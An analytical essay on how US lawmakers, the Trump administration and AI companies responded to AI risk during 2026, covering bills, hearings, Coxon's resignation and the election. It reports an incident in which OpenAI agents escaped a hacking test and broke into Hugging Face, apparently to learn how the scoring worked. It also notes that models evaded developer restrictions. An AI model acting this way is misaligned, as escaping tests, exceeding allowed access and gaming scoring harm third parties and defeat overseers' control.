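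Trump began his second term by revoking Biden's rules on AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how Trump later partly changed course. An executive order of 2 June authorised the National Security Agency to decide which AI systems count as "covered" frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. It also set up a voluntary procedure for developers to submit these systems for government review before release, whereas Biden's order had required companies to report their test results.

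A memorandum of 6 June directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but test it rigorously. It banned using AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans and allowed the government to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies.

Klare gives several causes for the change. Advanced models had evaded their developers' restrictions. Anthropic had revealed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in computer code that hackers could exploit, and experts expected Chinese companies to have similar models soon. Competition with China, usually an argument against regulating AI, was in this case a reason to check American models and repair vulnerable systems.

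The rule on ending contracts seems to be a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's effective altruism during the dispute, and he also declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. But his main objection was that a supplier wanted to set conditions on the military, and he would probably have resisted the same conditions from a company with no effective altruists. His hostility did not stop Trump from adopting a weak form of the testing that the AI safety movement had long wanted.

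### The Hugging Face incident and the employees' letter

Some members of Congress were worried well before the summer, but their worry led to bills only after an incident. At a meeting in April 2026, the Florida Democrat Maxwell Frost said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits before "the house is on fire", according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, where developers store and share code. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for roughly a week.

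In 2024, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was not convinced that Congress needed to crack down on advanced AI. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a Politico article quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that he first wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". But two days after OpenAI's disclosure, he introduced his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems and said in his press release that the danger was "no longer theoretical".

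The article also reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had opposed licences for advanced AI after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. He too introduced a bill on 23 July, an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. His position has changed less than Lieu's, because he has long favoured a single federal standard, which many companies prefer to separate state laws.

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" of 28 July, employees of AI companies urged the government to slow the automation of AI development. Groups with effective altruist donors had helped to organise the letter, but the lawmakers who acted that summer mostly cited the incident. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, led 18 members in asking House Speaker Mike Johnson for public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Greg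 Casar, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). In their letter, the members described advanced models as a risk to Americans' safety and warned that AI could displace millions of workers.

Casar had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their security lapses. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2 September 2026), he complained that neither company had been open enough. Casar shared the safety movement's fears, but he did not treat Anthropic more leniently because of its connections to the movement.

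### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he had spent the last four months. He warned in a post on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 142 million views within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Stanford Review later counted 27 members of Congress who had reposted it. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him.

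Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, while Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. A policy adviser quoted in *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, thought that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. But Bengio and Russell had testified to the Senate in 2023 about catastrophic risks. Coxon's warning followed an incident, reached a far larger audience than their testimony, and came eight weeks before an election.

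Opponents attacked Coxon's ties almost immediately. Cruz and Sacks shared posts questioning whether he had coordinated with non-profits that support liberal causes and warn about AI. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who now runs a group promoting the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon replied that the decision to leave was his own.

Lawmakers can hold such suspicions and still take the danger seriously. Cruz evidently doubted the source of the warnings, but in the same few days he called the situation "scary stuff" on television and said he hoped to make progress on a bill that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was preparing. The bill would require developers to work with government experts on testing for catastrophic risks such as nuclear and biological weapons.

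One senior Democrat had a different objection. Speaking anonymously, the member told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This objection was to the claim, and any unknown researcher might have faced it. Even so, the member supported a special committee on AI, partly because their own staff would then not have to study the subject.

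### Access to Congress

Rationalists and effective altruists gained a good deal of access to lawmakers at the same time. Soares used to struggle for their attention, but when he went to Washington to meet one representative after Coxon resigned, about six members of Congress came through the room, according to an Intelligencer article quoted by thezvi. They asked him basic questions, such as how much time was left and what they should do.

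The Future of Life Institute's conference on 15 September attracted other public figures besides Sanders and Bannon. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* lists Blackburn, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the heads of two big labour organisations, the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers, among the scheduled speakers. They could accept the movement's invitation without sharing its philosophy.

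A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on "rogue AI". Three of its five witnesses came from AI safety: METR's president Chris Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Hawley, who had denounced transhumanism a year earlier, took a leading part. An enthusiastic observer, whose account thezvi published, thought that most senators understood why an AI that helps build its successor might become harder to control. One senator asked whether they should simply make this illegal. The senators talked more about losing control of AI than about extinction, and the observer admitted that each senator had a policy to promote.

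In 2023 some Democrats were wary of the movement. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another republished Politico report, describes Black lawmakers' suspicion of the movement's mostly white and privileged members. Cory Booker, a New Jersey senator, said the field did not often reflect America's diversity. That concern may have reduced the movement's influence then, but it was not a prominent reason for Democrats to act or delay in 2026.

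None of this access produced a vote before the election. The House had four working days left when it returned on 14 September. On 15 September ten members from both parties asked their leaders to take up legislation immediately. In their letter, reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they described the recent incidents as "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Some Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess, but he cancelled the last day's votes and members left early.

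In the Senate, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to assess advanced AI systems. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that swarms of rogue agents had removed any remaining doubt about the threat. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had his own kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for voting on any of the Senate's proposals.

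The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Johnson, who controlled the House's timetable, publicly warned that emergency regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China" and said he did not want to smother innovation. He could make this case without mentioning effective altruism. Trump also opposed new regulation, and few Republican leaders would want to defy him weeks before an election. Democrats had a reason to wait too, since many expected to win and write the law themselves in 2027.

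### Casar, Sanders and the proposed ban

Casar is the clearest example of the rationalists' influence on a lawmaker. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist, Casar became convinced of the danger before the Hugging Face incident, by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This account is second-hand, and Mowshowitz would like it to be true, but Casar's proposals are close to the book's.

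The book was probably not enough by itself. On 12 August, Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) reported that Casar was still concentrating on privacy and limits on surveillance, which he hoped would appeal to civil libertarians on the right. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that he and Sanders called for the ban three weeks later, after a string of AI-powered cyberattacks. It seems likely that the book gave Casar an explanation of the danger and the attacks persuaded him that it was urgent. Coxon's resignation cannot have prompted the proposal, because it came five days after the announcement.

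Sanders's new emphasis on the risk of extinction from AI puzzled some people on the left. In May 2026 Nathalie Maréchal, a guest on the sceptical podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, said she had asked around in Washington about the reason and learned only that he had at some point decided that "the doomers were right". She thought he had long been right to focus on workers and was now abandoning them. However, he had already warned that AI would destroy jobs and enrich a few billionaires, and he had discussed its dangers publicly with Hinton in November 2025. He could therefore fit the fear of extinction into his existing view of powerful companies.

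Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. According to their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban any AI that outperforms humans in most areas or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

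Sanders, a democratic socialist, presents the bill as a way to stop "oligarchs", although Thiel and other wealthy investors paid for much of the early work on the danger it addresses. He is very unlikely to have adopted the policy out of loyalty to those donors.

The main objection to the bill was again China. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican quoted in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, doubted that China would hold back if the United States did. Casar answered that American limits would show China that the United States was serious about a treaty. He also said that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so a pause in the United States would slow both countries down. This second argument is plausible for companies that copy American models, but China also does original research, and a long pause might encourage it to do more.

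### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with the heads of six companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. The companies promised to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. The agreement is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Johnson, who was at the White House that day, promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

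Two weeks earlier Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and his officials had attacked effective altruism by name. Yet he invited Amodei, one of that campaign's main targets, and signed an agreement that makes sense only if AI carries some risk. The attack on Anthropic's ties did not keep the company out of this meeting.

The attack may still have helped Trump to resist anything stronger than the accord. Amodei had asked for coordinated limits on the pace of development, which the accord's audits did not provide. But Trump had opposed strict regulation since the start of his second term, when Coxon was unknown and few voters had heard of effective altruism. The industry also preferred voluntary measures to many of the bills in Congress. Trump had other reasons for his decision, so his hostility to the movement looks more like rhetoric than a cause.

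### After the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills but not afraid of superintelligence.

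The result gave each party a reason to hurry or delay. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that Obernolte hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress met on 3 January. The bill would provide $100 million a year for a federal centre to develop and test AI standards. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was meanwhile rewriting it. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only weaker state laws, and would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go on without him.

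Democrats also disagreed among themselves. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes an earlier split between supporters of a freeze on new data centres and moderates such as Gottheimer, who wanted to keep building to stay ahead of China. After the election, some future committee chairs lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take power from their own committees. This ordinary congressional rivalry could delay a law more than any argument about effective altruism.

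The AI measure with the broadest support at the end of the year was a tighter limit on selling advanced chips to China. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both wanted to add restrictions to the annual defence bill after revelations about Nvidia's dealings with Chinese customers. Some AI safety campaigners also favour such limits, but most members of Congress backed them to protect the US lead in AI. Republicans who oppose rules for American companies because of competition with China can support export limits for the same reason.

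Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI on 30 November. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to him, his proposals included mandatory safety tests, government power to block the training or release of a model, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks over concerns about security and alignment.

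Sacks replied that "regulatory capture could not be more obvious" and accused Anthropic's lobbyists of pursuing less high-minded aims than the essay's. Anthropic has answered such charges by noting that laws it supported exempt smaller developers. Comparing the essay with the bills the company lobbied for would be a more useful test of Sacks's claim than listing its employees' friends.

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's demand for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", and reports warnings from safety experts that Amodei's plan would still allow dangerous progress. Even if Amodei and the wider movement were running one campaign, they disagreed about its aims.

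By early December Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report, found growing interest among Democrats and some Republicans in independent testing, mandatory incident reporting and kill switches. But lawmakers had not agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws, or which committee should write it. A new group called Irreplaceable had begun a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.
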